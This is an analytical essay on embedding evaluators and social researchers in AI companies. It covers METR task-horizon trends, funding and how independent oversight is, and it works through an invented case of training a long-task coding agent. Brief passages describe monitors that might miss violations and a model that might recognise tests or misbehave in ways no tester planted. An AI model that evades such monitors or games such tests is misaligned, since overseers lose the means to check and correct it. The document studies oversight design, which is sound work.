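The assessment need not be short of money. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. One per cent of Anthropic's share, the proportion the Dutch study recommended for technology subsidies, would be at least $2 million a year, compared with the Arizona centre's initial budget of about $1.2 million a year. However, the partnership will test models and their safeguards, and the announcement doesn't mention social research. Anthropic also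 acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

### Twelve weeks of AI progress

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software work, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. If the trend continues, the horizon grows over t months by a factor of

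2^(t ÷ 3.6)

Over twelve weeks, or about 2.76 months, the length of task the best models can manage would grow by a factor of about 1.7. If they could manage 27-hour tasks when a researcher arrived, they could manage 46-hour tasks by the time the researcher left, an increase from a little over three working days to nearly six.

| Activity | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford panel's exchange with applicants | 2 weeks | 1.1-fold |
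| STIR laboratory stay | 12 weeks | 1.7-fold |
| Gap between Anthropic's mid-July models and METR's November review | 3.7 months | 2-fold |
| British work on the misinformation detector | 8 months | 4.7-fold |
| Fisher's original laboratory study | 33 months | about 575-fold |

The estimated growth in time horizons over 12 weeks is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, which would put the growth between 1.6-fold and 1.8-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in measuring how long the tasks take humans could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

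Using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Above 30 minutes, equal multiples added roughly equal difficulty, so a rise from 27 hours to 46 is probably a substantial step if the pattern holds for such long tasks.

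This pace is a bigger problem for some methods than for others. The decision protocol can keep up because each session deals with a choice an engineer faces that week. A survey or a set of scenarios describes what people expect from a particular kind of system, so it needs updating when the system changes.

Shorter formats are one answer. Lange and colleagues cite research by Flipse and van de Loo in which even a compressed schedule produced observable changes. They also cite a project by Smolka and Böschen that trained participants as "brokers" to bring the protocol into their own workplaces. A broker inside an AI company could continue the sessions through several releases, but might have a conflict of interest as an employee who reports to a manager and perhaps owns shares in the company.

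### What task length leaves out

The time horizon measures what a model can do, but the model's effects on society also depend on many other factors. If a hospital takes a year to approve new software, a model that can handle tasks 1.7 times as long will change nothing there for months. A company that lets its existing agents send emails without asking permission could affect millions of people overnight, even if the horizon stays the same.

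A METR (2026) note by one of the original time horizon study's main authors gives further reasons for caution. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. METR's tasks were self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over.

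How well the horizon describes work inside the companies is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam's comparison is compatible with rapid progress on tasks that a computer can check, because everyday research is messier than those tasks.

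Judgement is also improving, from a lower base. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Finding out how AI affects people therefore requires other evidence. *Reality Check* (2025) calls for a new evaluation ecosystem to understand AI's effects in the real world. An assessor can use the speed of AI progress to set a timetable, but not to decide which effects to look for.

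### A model for every purpose

Van Merkerk could limit his workshops to medical diagnostics, but nobody could invite representatives of everyone who might use a general-purpose model, let alone everyone its users might affect.

*Position* (2025), a paper calling for responsible, application-driven AI research, recommends asking how technology will function, for whom and to what effect. These questions suit a product such as a tutor or a tool for nurses, where older methods need little adaptation. They are less useful to the people training the underlying model, who may not know that anyone will build a tutor with it.

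*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes nearly the opposite recommendation. It proposes governing frontier AI rather than AI in general, on the grounds that AI has so many uses that a general-purpose governance regime is unlikely for now. That makes the number of organisations manageable, but an assessor at one of them still has to decide which effects to study.

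*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) argues for matching ethical methods to a technology's maturity. A frontier model is at several levels of maturity at once, since programmers may already depend on it while hospitals are only trying it out and the company is training its successor. Surveys suit the programmers, scenarios suit the hospitals, and the engineers training the successor need something closer to the decision protocol.

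A practical compromise is to assess one decision at a time. Whether an agent may spend money, or how long it may work before reporting back, is a fairly narrow question even when the model has thousands of uses. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar argues that people will use general-purpose systems only for purposes they can imagine, so ethicists should also influence which products developers build. Assessing decisions one by one would miss the question of which products to build, and it could also miss harm that builds up from many individually reasonable decisions.

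### Who makes the decisions

At Anthropic, Claude now makes many of the everyday technical choices that Fisher's protocol was meant to examine. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to the company's filing, Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported soon afterwards that Anthropic believed its progress was about to accelerate drastically.

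The parts of research other than coding are changing too. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Anthropic does about 90% of its research and development in collaboration with Claude, which handles large pieces of work under close human direction. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there in August.

People still set the goals, divide up the computing power, write the agents' instructions, decide which systems agents may enter, and accept or reject the results. An embedded researcher should spend more time on these decisions than on individual lines of code. Changing these decisions can also have a larger effect than changing the choices Fisher studied, because a changed instruction can affect thousands of agent runs.

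Reviewing may be the weakest of these human decisions. Infobae also reported that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, so an engineer who once read every line could hardly do so now. Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts showed that people can easily adopt an agent's preference as their own choice.

The protocol would therefore need two more questions: which options did the agent consider and drop, and did the engineer see any of them before approving the result? Agents leave logs, which give the embedded researcher a record that no laboratory scientist could supply from memory. But nobody could read the logs of 30,000 agents, and an AI-written summary might omit an important choice.

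### The argument over embedding

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes a practical case for working inside companies. It argues that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, controls and norms, which a tester cannot see from outside. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but Guston and Sarewitz made the same point about timing in 2002.

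*Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) extends the case to the humanities and social sciences. It recommends formal roles for researchers from these disciplines in core technical teams, and central hubs to provide training and maintain standards. It also says that these researchers need long engagements to learn the field and build relationships, and that there is far less agreement on how to organise or evaluate the work than on the case for doing it.

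The critic SE Gyges thinks that placing evaluators in a company gives false comfort. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but SE Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor acts for a government.

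The objection about authority is hard to answer while embedding remains voluntary. The objection about staff is also strong, since six evaluators among 30,000 agents would have 5,000 each. More people would help only if they knew what to look for. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

These criticisms apply less to Fisher's kind of embedded researcher, who doesn't certify that anything is safe. This kind of researcher needs little authority, but with none at all, the team can ignore every unwelcome point they raise. Fisher concluded from STIR that institutions should support regular, structured conversations that do not prescribe an answer. He also concluded that adapting these conversations to settings outside the laboratory needed further research.

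A company could appoint different people as facilitator and evaluator. Engineers are more likely to admit doubts to a facilitator who keeps confidences than to an evaluator who will publish a report, and the quarrel at SynBERC showed the risk of leaving an outsider's role undefined. The facilitator would still need a rule for reporting serious dangers. Charnock and colleagues list escalation among seven questions that companies and evaluators need to settle. The others are scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement and disclosure. They recommend starting now with model alignment and with the monitoring, permissions and security controls of internal agents.

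### An imagined decision about longer tasks

This example and its numbers are invented. A company trains a coding agent on tasks that would take a skilled person about a day. The team wants to add tasks that would take a person two weeks, with nobody checking the agent's work until the end. The agent might finish one of these longer tasks in a few hours. The training run is due to start in eight weeks.

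| Method | Who takes part | Time | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision protocol | An embedded researcher with the team lead, two training engineers and a monitoring engineer | One hour a week each for six weeks, or 24 staff hours | Training tasks, rewards and logging |
| Scenario workshop | Five company staff and ten outsiders, including customers, an insurer, a union official and junior programmers | A one-hour interview and a four-hour meeting each, or 75 hours | The product's default settings |
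| Early-warning survey | 1,000 people whose workplaces already use agents, including people who don't use them personally | 15 minutes each, and three weeks in all | Priorities for testing and for the next version |
| Stage gate | Five outside panellists with expertise in AI, security, social science and work | Three days each over two weeks | Whether and when the run starts |

In the **decision protocol**, the opportunity is the choice of task lengths for the next run. Under "considerations", the training engineers list test scores, computing costs and the launch date. When the embedded researcher asks what else depends on the choice, the monitoring engineer says the company's monitor reads short excerpts and nobody has tried it on two-week tasks. The alternatives now include making the agent stop and report at set points, rewarding it for asking when instructions are unclear, and keeping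 to one-day tasks until somebody has tested the monitor. The team expects to choose the reporting points, accepting some loss of speed.

This works only if the team can make the choice itself. If executives have already promised customers an agent that works unsupervised for longer, the engineers, like Giovanni, can describe their options but not act on them. The embedded researcher also needs to know enough about monitoring to recognise why short excerpts are a problem.

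Participants in the **scenario workshop** consider what might happen after release. In one scenario, the agent is right so often that customers stop reading its reports, and a mistake in a billing system goes unnoticed for months. In another, a new rule requires a person to approve each stage, and firms give the job to junior staff who approve everything. In a third, a rival sells an agent that never stops to report, and customers switch to it. A junior programmer at the workshop might point out that approving code they couldn't have written themselves is a poor way to learn. The company could respond by changing what the agent shows its reviewers.

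The outsiders would have to work from a general description, because the company would not reveal its training methods. Ten people also can't represent every kind of customer. The greatest danger is that participants make many plans and then do little, as happened in van Merkerk's trial. The company should therefore send somebody with authority over the default settings, and participants should write down who will do what before they leave.

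The **early-warning survey** asks how often people find an agent's mistake after somebody has relied on it, who was supposed to check, and whether they knew how to stop the agent. The team agrees beforehand to make reporting points compulsory if more than 10% of respondents have found a serious mistake in the past month. With a representative sample of 1,000, a 10% result would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. An independent survey firm recruits the respondents so that they are not all the company's users.

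Respondents can describe only the agents they have worked with, so the survey could miss a problem that first appears in two-week tasks. It is more useful as a baseline, because if the organisers repeat it every three months, the company can see whether late discoveries become more common after the new agent arrives.

At the **stage gate**, the panel decides whether to release computing power for the run, based on conditions it published in the first week. The monitor must catch at least 95 of 100 rule violations that testers planted in long tasks. The agent must stop promptly when told to. The team must answer the main concerns from the workshop and survey in writing, and a named executive must accept responsibility for the remaining risk. If the monitor catches only 80 violations, the panel can allow a smaller run in a sealed computer environment while engineers improve the monitor.

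A second review would come before employees use the trained model in their own work, since Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use. The gate could still fail if executives overruled the panel when a competitor announced a similar product, if the model recognised the tests, or if the agent misbehaved in a way that no tester had thought to plant.

The first three methods fit into the six weeks before the panel meets, so a team that passes on its first attempt loses no time. If it fails and needs another six weeks, the best models elsewhere would by then handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as when the delay began, if METR's trend holds. A company that could waive the gate would be under pressure to do so to avoid this commercial disadvantage.

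### A trial inside several companies

A company makes too few large training runs for anyone to test a stage gate by random assignment. The decision protocol is easier to test because dozens of teams write training tasks, set agents' permissions and decide how to check the agents' work. Several companies could each volunteer some of these teams.

The trial could follow the design suggested earlier for laboratories. Half the teams, chosen at random, would use the protocol for an hour a week over six weeks, while the rest talked to a facilitator about ordinary project planning and received the protocol afterwards. Both groups would use the same generation of models over the same weeks, so a sudden advance in AI would affect them equally. In a before-and-after study, researchers could easily mistake that advance for an effect of the conversations.

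Teams that share a manager or a set of agent instructions would have to be in the same group, or changes would spread from one group to the other. Before the trial, every team would list the main decisions it expected to make in the next three months and say what it planned to do about each.

Assessors employed by neither the companies nor the facilitators would check the results at the end of the six weeks and again 12 weeks later. They could work largely from planning documents and code repositories, which record the date of every change to an agent's instructions or permissions. Somebody else would first remove references to the sessions from these records, so that the assessors didn't know which teams had used the protocol.

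The size of the trial depends on the effect it needs to detect. Suppose 20% of the comparison teams and 60% of the protocol teams make a substantial change for safety or the public, not counting efficiency gains. About 23 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 40% of the protocol teams made such a change, each group would need about 82 teams. Assigning related teams to the same group would increase both numbers. With 46 teams and four participants from each, the weekly meetings would take about 1,100 staff hours across all the companies.

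The companies could redact technical details but would agree before the trial started to publish the counts, including how many teams dropped out. They could pay into a common fund controlled by a university or research council, so that no company could end the trial by withdrawing its money after disappointing results. The results would still apply only to teams willing to take part.

This design would test for changed decisions, the second step on the ladder. Some changes would also allow a test of the later steps. For example, if a team added reporting points to an agent, the company could switch them on for a random half of the business customers who agreed to take part. Outside researchers could then ask the customers' staff in both halves how many serious mistakes they had found too late.
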